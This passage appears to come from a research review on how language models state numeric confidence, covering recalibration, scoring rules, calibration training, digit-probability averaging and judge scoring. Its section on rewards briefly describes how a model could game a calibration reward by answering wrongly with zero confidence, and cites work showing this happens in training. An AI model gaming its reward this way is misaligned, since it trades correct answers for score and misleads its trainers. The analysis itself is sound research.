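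Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, placed 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 in short sentences and measured how far apart language models' internal activations were for each pair of numbers. In the layers of Llama-3-8B where the logarithmic pattern was strongest, differences between the numbers' logarithms explained 83% to 88% of the variation in these distances, while differences between the numbers themselves explained 14% to 32%. The logarithmic pattern also fitted better in Mistral-7B.

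Earlier studies disagreed about how models represent numbers. Some researchers concluded that the scale is evenly spaced because they could recover numbers from activations with a probe, a simple function fitted to read off a property. Cacioli argues that a straight-line probe can succeed even though the whole scale is compressed, because a short stretch of a logarithmic curve is nearly straight. Other researchers found that models represent each digit separately. Cacioli also found traces of digit structure, but the number of digits explained only 8% to 15% of the variation in distances, compared with 55% to 63% for the logarithm of the number.

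Probes can also recover the logarithm directly. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026), a probe recovered it almost perfectly from Mistral-7B on one set of prompts, partly because the probe had fitted the format of those prompts. On other material, it explained about half of the variation.

Compression could matter for confidence ratings because a model that used a compressed number scale to express confidence would have the least space between values near the top, where most of its ratings fall. On a logarithmic scale, the step from 10 to 20 is about 13 times as large as the step from 90 to 95. But if the numbers are percentages, the two steps are nearly equal in log-odds, at 0.81 and 0.75.

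No one has shown that models express confidence this way. These experiments concern numbers that a model reads in a sentence, and a compressed scale can still carry exact values, as the unevenly spaced marks on a slide rule do. The internal pattern also didn't reliably predict what the models could do. Llama could tell two quantities apart when they differed by about 20%, but Mistral showed no such threshold despite having a similar pattern. Both models performed at chance when comparing durations or distances, even though their activations for these also followed a logarithmic scale.

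Cacioli also changed the models' activations, either along the direction that encoded size or in random directions, and compared the effects on the models' judgements. Changes along the size direction had 4.1 times as large an effect as random ones in early layers, where the logarithmic pattern was weakest, but only 1.2 times as large an effect in later layers, where the pattern was strongest. To connect this work to stated confidence, researchers would have to run the same kind of test while a model is choosing its rating.

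## Turning stated numbers into probabilities

The best argument for reading stated confidence as a cardinal measure relies on how often the model's answers are right and makes no claim about what happens inside the model. If answers rated 80 are right 80% of the time and answers rated 40 are right 40% of the time, then an answer rated 80 is twice as likely to be right as one rated 40. Counting right answers gives the scale both its zero and its unit. That may be all someone needs to decide whether to rely on an answer, just as people can use a rain forecast without knowing what the forecaster was thinking.

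Unadjusted numbers seldom match frequencies so well. When GPT-5.2 states 95, its most common number, it is right 85% of the time. But anyone with a record of past answers can replace each stated number with the percentage of answers given that number that were right, which researchers call recalibration. In the earlier example of 100 answers, 60 of the 69 rated 95 were right, and so were 20 of the 31 rated 80. A 95 therefore becomes 60/69, or 87%, and an 80 becomes 20/31, or 65%. On these 100 answers, ECE falls from 0.10 to 0.

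The 15-point gap between the ratings has become a 22-point gap between frequencies, which has a clear meaning but rests on few answers. The 95% confidence intervals are about 47% to 79% for answers rated 80 and 77% to 93% for those rated 95. Simple replacement can even make calibration worse. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) reports that replacing the numbers in each bin with the bin's accuracy raised the expected calibration error (ECE) of Llama-3.2-3B on new MMLU questions from 0.176 to 0.232.

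### Isotonic regression and Platt scaling

Isotonic regression works like simple replacement but also assumes that accuracy never falls as the stated number rises. It starts with the accuracy at each value and merges neighbouring values whenever the higher one has the lower accuracy. In the variant of the example where the model rated 30 of the 69 answers 90 instead of 95, accuracy was 65% at 80, 93% at 90 and 82% at 95. The last two are out of order, so isotonic regression merges them, and both 90 and 95 become 60/69, or 87%.

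Isotonic regression uses the stated numbers only to rank the answers. Relabeling 80, 90 and 95 as 1, 2 and 700 gives the same result. The method can turn an ordinal scale into an absolute one because it calculates the probabilities from how often the answers were right. Good calibration after isotonic regression is therefore no evidence that the gaps between the model's original numbers were meaningful.

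Platt scaling fits a smooth curve instead. In the version used by Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, a stated confidence $c$ becomes

$$\hat{c} = \sigma\bigl(a \operatorname{logit}(c) + b\bigr), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where $\sigma$ turns log-odds back into a probability. The software chooses $a$ and $b$ to make the observed right and wrong answers as probable as possible.

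Unlike isotonic regression, Platt scaling depends on the spacing of the numerals. In the two-value example, the curve passes through both frequencies when $a$ is about 0.83 and $b$ about −0.56. It would turn a 90, which the model never wrote, into 78%. *Pinocchio* (2026) uses a version with $c$ itself in place of its log-odds, which would turn the 90 into 81%. We can't tell which curve is right until the model writes some 90s. The order alone implies only that the probability for a 90 should be between 65% and 87%.

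Shen tested 11 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA, fitting each curve on 200 questions and evaluating it on the rest. Both methods lowered ECE in 21 of the 22 combinations of model and benchmark. The table shows three of those 21 and the exception, whose ECE was already low.

| Model and test | Accuracy | ECE as stated | ECE after Platt | ECE after isotonic | AUROC as stated |
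|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-1B, ARC-Challenge | 25.5% | 0.687 | 0.030 | 0.028 | 0.52 |
| Llama3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 50.7% | 0.401 | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.52 |
| Gemma3-12B, TruthfulQA | 67.1% | 0.262 | 0.085 | 0.028 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, ARC-Challenge | 91.8% | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.028 | 0.66 |

Gemma3-1B shows that confidence scores can have a low ECE and still be of little use. Its stated confidence averaged about 94, and after recalibration its numbers must lie close to 25%, about the accuracy of guessing on four-option questions. It's useful to know that the model is guessing, but a reader still can't tell which guesses are right.

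### What recalibration can't fix

Recalibration can't separate answers that the model rated the same. All 69 answers rated 95 get a probability of 87%, including the nine wrong ones. Platt scaling with a positive slope leaves the order of the answers and the AUROC unchanged. Isotonic regression can correct a reversal, as it did with 90 and 95, but only by merging values. In Shen's study, it reduced about 20 distinct values to five on average, and to one in the worst cases.

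A recalibrated number is also an average over a group of answers. Suppose that 40 of the 69 answers were about history, with 39 right, and 29 were about chemistry, with 21 right. A stated 95 then means about 98% in history and 72% in chemistry, so the recalibrated figure of 87% is wrong for both. As Matta and colleagues point out, calibration is a property of the confidence numbers together with a particular set of questions. If next month's questions are all about chemistry, the recalibrated figure will be about 15 points too high.

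For each of five models, Shen took a confidence cutoff meant to keep errors among the accepted answers to 20% on ARC-Challenge, then applied it to TruthfulQA. All five models exceeded the limit, and almost half of the answers accepted from Llama3.1-8B were wrong. Sharing corrections between models also worked poorly. In a comparison using temperature scaling, which only divides the log-odds by a constant, using one constant per test for all models left an average ECE of 0.155, while a separate constant for each model and test left 0.072.

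*On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs* finds that the reliability of stated scores also depends strongly on how the researcher asks for them, though some prompts produce well-calibrated scores. A new prompt may therefore need a new map, just as a new model or subject does. Fitting a map can take little data. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) found that 50 labelled examples improved calibration substantially on mathematics questions, although it used scores based on token probabilities rather than stated scores.

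### One number, different frequencies

Within a single task, the same stated number can correspond to different probabilities as difficulty changes. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) built LifeEval, a test that varies difficulty and little else. The test gives the model an American's sex and an age the person has reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Government life tables give the true probability for each guess, so the researchers could compare every stated number with it.

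Across 11 models, average confidence was 34.2% for the one-year margin, where the true chance was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the 20-year margin, where the true chance was 92.0%. The models had the order right, but their confidence rose by only 46 percentage points while the true chance rose by 82.

People are also overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard–easy effect. Michael and colleagues attribute this to confidence being a noisy signal that follows difficulty less closely than accuracy does.

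The numbers stated by the five models trained to reason at length had an average correlation of 0.94 with the true chances, compared with 0.48 for the other six models. Some of these five may have memorised the life tables. A language model that checked the answers found strong signs of this in about 71% of answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, but in only one of 751 from Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose ECE was just 0.04. This last result is good evidence that a model can state numbers with roughly the right spacing when the question is about a familiar kind of chance.

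The same model did far worse at judging its own exam answers. The table compares logic questions from the US law school admission test with reading questions from the SAT, a college admission test.

| Model | Logic: average confidence | Logic: accuracy | Reading: average confidence | Reading: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 81% | 42% | 84% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 36% | 79% | 93% |
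| GPT-o3 | 82% | 97% | 76% | 98% |

Sonnet 3.7's average confidence was a little over 80 on both exams, but its accuracy was 42% on one and 98% on the other. Pooling the exams would hide this difference. The model got 205 of the 259 questions right, or 79%, with an average confidence of 83%, so recalibrating on the pooled answers would barely change its average confidence. GPT-4o was more confident on the exam it mostly failed, so even the order of its two averages is wrong.

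These models date from 2024 and 2025. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 leading models on 200 questions and found that newer models were not always better calibrated. It also found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

### Why the Brier score rewards the true probability

Developers can also train a model to state better numbers instead of correcting them afterwards. This requires a proper scoring rule, which is a penalty that is lowest, on average, when the model states its true chance of being right.

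Under the Brier score, a model gets the lowest average penalty by stating the true chance that its answer is right. If the model states $c$ and the true chance is $p$, the average penalty is $(c-p)^2 + p(1-p)$. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.21 if the model states 0.7 and 0.30 if it states 1.

The squares are necessary because a penalty equal to the plain distance between $c$ and the result (1 or 0) would average $p + (1-2p)c$. This is a straight line in $c$, so its lowest point is always at one end of the scale. With a 70% chance, stating 1 would give an average penalty of 0.30, while the honest 0.7 would give 0.42. A model that minimised this penalty would write only 0 or 1, unless its chance was exactly 50%.

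The logarithmic score, with a penalty of $-\ln c$ for a right answer and $-\ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one, is also proper. Both it and the Brier score give the lowest average penalty when the stated number equals the true probability, but they measure the size of an error differently, much as differences in probability and in log-odds do. Under the Brier score, stating a number 0.09 too high adds 0.0081 to the average penalty anywhere on the scale. Under the logarithmic score, stating 0.99 when the true probability is 0.9 adds almost nine times as much as stating 0.59 when it is 0.5.

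A problem arises when the same reward also shapes the answers. A model that cared only about its Brier score could give an answer that is certainly wrong, state a confidence of 0 and avoid any penalty. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore add a point for a correct answer:

$$R = z - (c-z)^2,$$

where $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model states its true chance $p$, the average reward is $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. This grows with $p$, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

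The same addition doesn't work for the logarithmic score. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being correct would earn $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$ on average, which is less than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) works out which rewards are open to this trick and shows that it can occur in training on real datasets. A Brier penalty is safe if it is weighted no more heavily than the point for correctness.

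### Training models to state calibrated numbers

Early work used labelled examples instead of rewards. In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3 on about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems, each paired with GPT-3's own answer and a confidence score. The score was GPT-3's accuracy on that type of problem, so even an easy problem got a low score if its type was hard.

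They then tested the model on other kinds of arithmetic. On questions with several correct answers, such as naming a prime number below 208, its Brier score was 0.22, compared with 0.34 for a constant confidence chosen on the training problems. On multiplication and division it did no better than the constant. It also seemed to write only percentages that had appeared in training, which suggests it had learned a set of labels and could not fill in the values between them.

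Recent methods mostly use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many responses and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-8B on trivia to state its confidence from 0 to 10, using the logarithmic score as the reward. They fixed each answer before the model stated its confidence, and they rewarded only the confidence, so the model could not increase its reward by answering badly.

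Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one paragraph, and rewarded the model's answers and confidence together. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model would sometimes lack the information it needed. Lee and Lee (2026) repeated the method in *RL-ARC*, training on mathematics problems.

In the table, "before" means the original model in the study by Bani-Harouni and colleagues. In the other two studies, it means the same model trained with a reward for correctness alone.

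| Study | Test | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bani-Harouni and colleagues | trivia, as in training | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Bani-Harouni and colleagues | medical questions | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Bani-Harouni and colleagues | commonsense questions | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Damani and colleagues | HotpotQA, as in training | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
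| Damani and colleagues | six other tests | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Lee and Lee | mathematics, as in training | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Lee and Lee | six other tests | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.54 |

On the kind of question used in training, an ECE of 0.02 or 0.03 comes close to what a cardinal reading requires. Training also raised AUROC, which no increasing relabelling of the old numbers could have done, so it must have changed which answers get the higher numbers.

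On new kinds of questions, the numbers still help to rank answers, but their average error of about 20 points is too large to treat a stated 80 as an 80% probability. Damani and colleagues found the same difference when they added up a model's confidence in mutually exclusive answers. The sums were close to 1 on HotpotQA but above 1 on other tests.

Damani and colleagues also had the model write an analysis of its uncertainty before stating a number. Without the analysis, the trained model's ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. When the model trained only for correctness wrote an analysis, its ECE fell from 0.37 to 0.34, so the reward accounts for most of the improvement.

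The training can make answers less accurate. HotpotQA accuracy was 63.0% without the Brier term and 62.1% with it, but Lee and Lee found that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on mathematics fell from 59.5% to 52.1%. Their variant, which also asks the model for its confidence in its reasoning, brought accuracy back up to 56.7%.

ECE can also fall sharply when a model learns roughly how often it succeeds. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model carrying out tasks step by step stated an average confidence of 47.5%, but only 5.7% of its steps succeeded. Training with calibration rewards lowered its average confidence to between 8% and 16%. Much of the improvement in ECE came from the model learning that success was rare, and AUROC on the early steps rose by only 0.05 to 0.10.

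### Whether training widens the range of numbers

Bani-Harouni and colleagues' model mostly wrote 8 or higher before training, and afterwards it used more of the scale, including low values. Others have found the clustering harder to reduce. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), Qwen3-14B's average confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 for 437 training steps in the longest run with a Brier reward, while accuracy varied between 0.69 and 0.81. The researchers had tuned these runs only lightly.

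In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained the smaller Qwen3-8B with the reward from Damani and colleagues. ECE fell but AUROC did not rise, because the model only shifted its stated confidence among a few high values. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

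Their explanation is that a model can't learn from numbers it never tries. If the model writes value $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, and that value earns $u_i$ on average, training pushes the value's token score up or down in proportion to

$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J),$$

where $J$ is the average reward over all values. Consider an answer with a 40% chance of being right, from a model that nearly always writes 95. Writing 40 would improve the Brier term by about 0.30. But if the model writes 40 only once in a thousand attempts, the push towards it is about 0.0003.

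Wang and colleagues therefore train the model on examples before training it with rewards. They sample 50 responses to each question and give each response a target halfway between the question's success rate and the response's own result, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If 30 of the 50 are right, each right response gets 0.8 and each wrong one 0.3, which average to the success rate of 0.6. They then draw equal numbers of examples for each target value, so that training covers the whole scale. Starting from this version improved both calibration and the separation of right from wrong answers with all five reward methods, across 16 tests.

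The choice of examples also decided the outcome of *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, whose author registered the plan before collecting the data. The aim was to teach Gemma 3 4B to state in one attempt what ten attempts would reveal. For each of 2,000 trivia questions, the model answered ten times, and the number of right answers set the target, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. (The study calls this self-consistency, but the target depends on the answer key, since ten identical wrong answers get 5%.)

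Under the plan, the training set included only questions whose most common answer was right, to avoid training the model on mistakes. This filter removed 893 questions and nearly all the low targets, so the model could do well in training by always writing 95. AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%. Under the plan's rules, these results meant the work should stop.

The exploratory version, which reached an AUROC of 0.774, restored the missing questions. A control model trained on the same targets in shuffled order scored only 0.501, so the gain came from matching the targets to the right questions. On MMLU, which was not in the training data, AUROC rose from 0.535 to 0.616. But 85% of the training questions had either no right answers or ten, which may explain why the trained model stated 5% or 95% almost every time. Those two numbers were too extreme to read as probabilities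 without recalibration.

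## Finer values from token probabilities

Retraining is one way to get more than a few distinct confidence values from a model. Another is to use its token probabilities, which several methods do to turn a few round numbers into a nearly continuous score. When a model writes 95, it also gives some probability to digits it doesn't write. It may have been almost certain to write 95 or nearly as likely to write 85, and the written number is the same in both cases.

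Merdjanovska and colleagues show that the round numbers leave very few cutoffs for someone who wants to accept only a model's more confident answers. They had Qwen3-32B label 872 film-review sentences as positive or negative and rate its confidence from 0 to 100. It used only eight values (60, 65, 70, 75, 85, 90, 95 and 98), and more than half of its ratings were 95. One cutoff rejects 23.6% of the answers, and the rest are 97.9% accurate. The next cutoff rejects 39.7%, and the rest are 98.7% accurate.

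### Accuracy–rejection curves

An accuracy–rejection curve plots this trade-off. The horizontal axis shows the share of answers rejected, starting with the lowest-rated, and the vertical axis shows the accuracy of the rest. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) credits the method to Nadeem and colleagues. The area under the curve is the average accuracy that Shrivastava and colleagues used to score relative confidence, so random ratings again score about the model's overall accuracy.

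When a model uses few distinct ratings, its curve has few real points, so the area under it depends on how researchers fill the gaps. Many join the points with straight lines. Merdjanovska and colleagues recommend steps, which hold accuracy constant until the next usable cutoff. The choice matters most at the right-hand end, because by convention the curve reaches 100% accuracy when every answer is rejected.

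Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and gives every answer the same rating. Its accuracy-rejection curve has only two points, 60% accuracy when no answers are rejected and 100% when all of them are. Joining the points with a straight line gives an area under the curve of 0.80, even though the ratings are useless. If they are joined with a step instead, the area is 0.60, the same as for random ratings.

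The table gives Qwen3-32B's average areas over four classification datasets, with each method's rank.

| Method | Straight lines | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among four sampled answers | 0.808 (1st) | 0.683 (5th) |
| Stated confidence | 0.758 (2nd) | 0.713 (4th) |
| Stated confidence in the better of two guesses | 0.757 (3rd) | 0.731 (2nd) |
| Mean of four stated confidences | 0.741 (4th) | 0.734 (1st) |
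| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.723 (5th) | 0.723 (3rd) |

Agreement among four answers falls from first place to last. This method can produce at most four values, and every answer with unanimous samples gets the highest one. No cutoff can separate those answers, but a straight line up to 100% credits the method with separating them. The area for token probability doesn't change, because its values are varied enough to leave hardly any gaps to fill.

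Random ratings had an area of 0.652 on the same data, which should be close to the model's accuracy. If straight lines join the points, a constant rating would then get an area of about (0.652 + 1)/2, or 0.83, and beat all five methods. Merdjanovska and colleagues trace the practice of using straight lines to a general-purpose function in scikit-learn, a popular software library, that joins any set of points this way.

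### Averaging over the digits

To get finer values, Merdjanovska and colleagues average over the digits the model might have written. If $P_1(d)$ is the probability that the tens digit is $d$, and $P_2(d)$ the probability that the units digit is $d$, the confidence becomes

$$c = \sum_{d=0}^{9} 10d\,P_1(d) + \sum_{d=0}^{9} d\,P_2(d).$$

Suppose the tens digit is 9 with probability 0.6 and 8 with probability 0.4, and the units digit is 5 with probability 0.7 and 0 with probability 0.3. The tens contribute 90 × 0.6 + 80 × 0.4 = 86 and the units contribute 5 × 0.7 = 3.5, so the confidence is 89.5. If the model were certain to write 95, the confidence would be 95.

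This calculation takes a shortcut. If the model wrote a 9 first, the units probabilities apply only to numbers that start with 9, and the model might have favoured other units digits after an 8. The exact average is

$$0.6 \times (90 + 3.5) + 0.4 \times (80 + u),$$

where $u$ is the average units digit after an 8. Finding $u$ would require running the model again with an 8 in place of the 9. Since $u$ must lie between 0 and 9, the exact average is between 88.1 and 91.7, so the shortcut can't be far off here.

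The method also requires a model that writes each digit as a separate token and software that provides the token probabilities. The service that Merdjanovska and colleagues used for Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not provide them. A rating of 100 needs separate treatment, because the formula would count its first digit as 10.

### How much the extra values add

On the two-label film reviews, averaging over digits increases the number of distinct values from eight to 630. On the other three datasets it gives between 1,466 and 2,227 distinct values, while the written ratings give at most 12. It also raises the stepwise area from 0.713 to 0.736. Taking the mean of four stated confidences has about the same effect but takes four times as much compute.

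The gain in information is far smaller than the gain in distinct values. AUROC rises only from 0.661 to 0.670, and ECE falls only from 0.235 to 0.234. AUROC is the best guide of the three measures here because splitting ties at random leaves it unchanged on average. The stepwise area can rise even when the new distinctions are meaningless. For example, adding a tiny random number to each rating would also create hundreds of values and would tend to raise the area as long as higher-rated answers were right more often.

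Merdjanovska and colleagues' example of the method's practical value has the same weakness. To reach 98% accuracy on the film reviews, someone using the written ratings must reject 39.7% of the answers, while averaging over digits reduces this to 28.1%. But the cutoff that rejects 23.6% leaves 14 errors among about 667 answers, one too many to meet the target.

The published percentages also imply that the roughly 140 answers between the two cutoffs contain seven errors. Rejecting 23 of those answers at random would bring the expected accuracy to 98% with only about 26% of all answers rejected. So in this example, the finer scores do no better than chance at choosing which tied answers to reject.

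The nearly unchanged ECE is weaker evidence against the method, because ECE doesn't always reflect large differences in how informative scores are. It didn't when Ghosh and colleagues compared confidence labels with agreement among samples.

A separate test also found a small gain in AUROC. Wang, Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with a Brier reward, then averaged the ten digits that could follow "0." in its confidence ratings, weighting each by its probability. On mathematics questions, AUROC rose from 0.824 to 0.836, but calibration got slightly worse, with ECE rising from 0.145 to 0.150. On other kinds of questions, AUROC rose by only 0.003.

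### G-Eval and the problem of ties

The idea of weighting scores by their probabilities became well known through research on models that judge text. Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, had GPT models rate summaries, for instance from 1 to 5 for coherence. One rating often dominated, and the models mostly wrote whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals, so many summaries tied. Liu and colleagues replaced the written rating with the weighted score

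$$\sum_i p(s_i)\,s_i,$$

where $p(s_i)$ is the probability of rating $s_i$. GPT-4 did not provide token probabilities at the time, so they sampled 20 ratings for each summary and used the frequencies instead. Weighting raised the average rank correlation with human ratings from 0.502 to 0.514 for GPT-4, and from 0.346 to 0.401 for GPT-3.5.

Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) point out in *TrustJudge* that the probabilities of the ratings may not add up to 1, because the model can also give probability to other tokens. If a 4 has probability 0.5, a 5 has 0.3 and other text has 0.2, the formula gives 3.5, which is lower than either rating. Dividing by the ratings' total probability, 0.8, gives about 4.4.

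In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had models rate each response in a pair from 1 to 9, then checked which got the higher score. On RewardBench, a collection of pairs in which one response is known to be preferred, replacing the most probable rating with the probability-weighted mean raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 72.2% to 79.3%.

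Almost all of this improvement comes from breaking ties. GPT-4o's most probable ratings were tied in 17% of pairs, and a tie counts as half right. In those pairs, the mean was higher for the better response 72% of the time, which adds 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or 3.7 percentage points. When the most probable ratings differed, they were about as accurate as the mean.

### What the average assumes

Averaging the numbers a model might write treats the step from 50 to 60 as equal to the step from 85 to 95, which has to be shown before the numbers can be read as cardinal. Suppose a model is equally likely to write 95 or 50 for one answer and always writes 75 for another. The averages are 72.5 and 75, so the second answer ranks higher. Relabelling 75 as 60 keeps the three numbers in order but puts the first answer ahead, and rankings based on the means of ordinal ratings can be reversed in the same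 way.

The 72.5 also poorly describes what the model would write, since the model never writes a number near it for this answer. The split between 95 and 50 may be more informative than the average, for example if it reflects two readings of the question.

Sometimes the spacing between values doesn't matter. If a model only ever splits its probability between 90 and 95, a higher average means a higher probability of 95, whatever the true distance between them. This may be common, because models use so few values.

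Researchers can also compare whole distributions by order alone. Let $X$ and $Y$ be random ratings of two responses, drawn from the model's probabilities. The first response wins if

$$P(X > Y) - P(X < Y)$$

is positive. When Wang, Zhang and Choi used this rule, GPT-4o's accuracy was 87.8%, compared with 88.0% for the mean, and Llama's was 78.9%, compared with 79.3%. Nearly all the improvement over the most probable rating therefore remains when the method uses no information about spacing. The unwritten digits contain a finer order than the written ones, but their success in ranking is not evidence that the numbers are evenly spaced.

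The drawback of this rule is that its results can be circular. Suppose a model is equally likely to rate response A 2, 4 or 9, response B 1, 6 or 8, and response C 3, 5 or 7. A beats B in five of the nine combinations, B beats C in five, and C beats A in five. As with the child choosing ice cream, no single number for each response can represent these comparisons. Comparing means avoids the circle because all three responses have a mean of 5.

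The median also depends only on order, but it is usually one of the values the model already writes, so it doesn't break many ties. GPT-4o's accuracy with the median was 84.6%, only slightly better than with the most probable rating. The median can also jump, as it does from one value to the other in the example of 95 and 50 when the probability of 95 crosses one half.

Lukasik, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regression-aware Inference with LLMs*, show that the best summary of a model's probabilities depends on how errors are penalised. In one example, a model reads a product review and gives probability 0.3 to one star, 0.3 to three stars and 0.4 to five. If those probabilities are right, five stars is the guess most likely to be exactly right. The median, three stars, minimises the average distance from the true rating, and the mean, 3.2, minimises the average squared distance. Choosing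 the mean for this reason assumes that distances between stars are meaningful. *JudgeMoE* (2026) adds that the mean is the natural one-number summary when the model's distribution of scores matches that of human raters.

*DLawBench* (2026), a test of legal consultation, uses the median to combine scores from three judging models. If two models give a 1 and the third gives a 0, the median is 1, while the mean is about 0.67, a score that none of them gave.

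Researchers with labelled answers can fit a function that predicts correctness from the probability of each rating. The data then determine how much each rating counts, so the researchers don't have to assume any spacing between ratings. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) records the log-probabilities this would need, one for each rating from 1 to 5. But some probabilities may be missing. The service it used for Gemini 2.5 Flash returned only the 20 most probable tokens, so any rating outside those 20 got a fixed value of 1 in 100,000.

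Training can also justify the spacing. *ConfTuner* assumes "for simplicity" that its confidence tokens stand for evenly spaced probabilities, but it then trains the model with a penalty based on those probabilities. *TRACT* (2025) similarly builds the average into the training of models that predict scores. There is less reason to expect evenly spaced numbers from a model without such training.

### Averaging repeated ratings

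If token probabilities aren't available, you can estimate the same mean by averaging repeated ratings of the same answer. In the example with an average of 89.5, individual ratings have a standard deviation of 5.4 points if the two digits are treated as independent. The standard error is then 2.7 points for the mean of four ratings and 1.2 points for the mean of 20. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) studied confidence based on agreement among sampled answers and concluded that 10 to 20 samples are enough for stable calibration estimates, whereas Merdjanovska and colleagues used only four.

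A new sample can also contain a different answer. If two responses are "positive, 95%" and two are "negative, 95%", the mean of the stated numbers is 95%, even though the responses contradict each other. The averaged ratings should therefore all be for the same answer.

*Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (Thelwall and Yang, 2025) reports the largest comparison of the two kinds of average. GPT-4o mini scored 96,800 journal articles from 1 to 4, five times each. Thelwall and Yang compared the scores with the average quality of each department's research, because the official scores of individual articles no longer exist. Weighting the scores by token probability slightly improved the correlation, but asking the model to state the percentage chance of each score made it substantially worse.

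Averaging makes the ranking more stable but doesn't give the scores a fixed scale. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), two open OpenAI models rated solutions to research-level mathematics problems, and each solution's score was the mean of 64 ratings. Different prompts shifted the scores, but the rank correlations between prompts were all above 0.9. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), the average score over paraphrased prompts correlated with human scores at 0.54 or 0.55 on three datasets, compared with 0.44 to 0.47 for the most common score.

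Repeated sampling has a clear advantage when a model reasons before it writes a number, because most of the uncertainty may then lie in the reasoning. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that asking GPT-4o for a brief explanation first cut the standard deviation of its rating probabilities from 0.103 to 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1. *G-VEval* (2024) describes a full average as covering every explanation the model might have given, weighted by its probability. The digit probabilities after one explanation leave out the variation between explanations. Merdjanovska and colleagues found that, with reasoning switched on, Qwen3-32B had a stepwise area of 0.768 for the mean of four stated confidences and 0.739 for a single one, but they report no results for digit averaging in that setting.

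Digit averaging may also help less as models grow. Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, found that weighting by token probability improved on both plain scores and pairwise comparisons for political texts. But *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (2026) notes in discussing their results that larger models often give nearly all the probability to one score, so the average is almost the same as the written number. Lukasik and colleagues saw the gain shrink with model size in Google's older PaLM-2 models. When these models rated the similarity of two sentences from 0 to 5, using the mean of 16 samples instead of the most probable score lowered the typical error from 1.078 to 1.028 in the smallest model tested, but only from 0.628 to 0.610 in the largest.

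## What a stated confidence reports inside the model

Token probabilities show how likely a model was to write each number, but not why. Treating stated confidence as a measure of the model's own confidence assumes that the model has some internal state to measure. Even an ordinal reading requires that state to vary by degree. Taking the number literally also requires assuming that it is the chance of being correct, but a model could have an internal state that varies by degree and has little to do with being correct.

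Researchers look for this quantity in a model's activations, the lists of numbers that the model computes for each token at each layer. The model turns the last layer's list for the latest token into probabilities for the next token. A token's activations can depend on earlier tokens but not on later ones, so researchers can find out when a model forms its confidence.

### Confidence before anyone asks for it

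*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) mainly studies Gemma 3 27B, a Google model with 62 layers. The prompt contains a trivia question and the model's earlier answer, followed by a line break and then a question about how likely the answer is to be correct. The model replies with one of ten ordered classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

The model might evaluate the answer only at the end of the prompt, when it has to choose a class. Or it might do so by the line break and look up the result later. Nothing before the line break mentions confidence, so any confidence signal there must have formed without a request for it. (The prompt does begin by saying that the model will see an answer it gave before, which might hint at a check.)

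Kumaran and colleagues tested these possibilities by changing the activations in four ways. In the steering experiment, they averaged the activations for 25 correct answers rated "Almost certain" and for 25 correct answers rated "No chance", then took the difference between the averages. Adding this difference at the line break raised the stated confidence, and subtracting it lowered the confidence. The effect was strongest in layers 21 to 25 at the line break and in layers 30 to 35 at the colon, where the model is about to write its rating. Steering one token after the line break had no effect, so the changes in confidence were not simply the result of disturbing the model.

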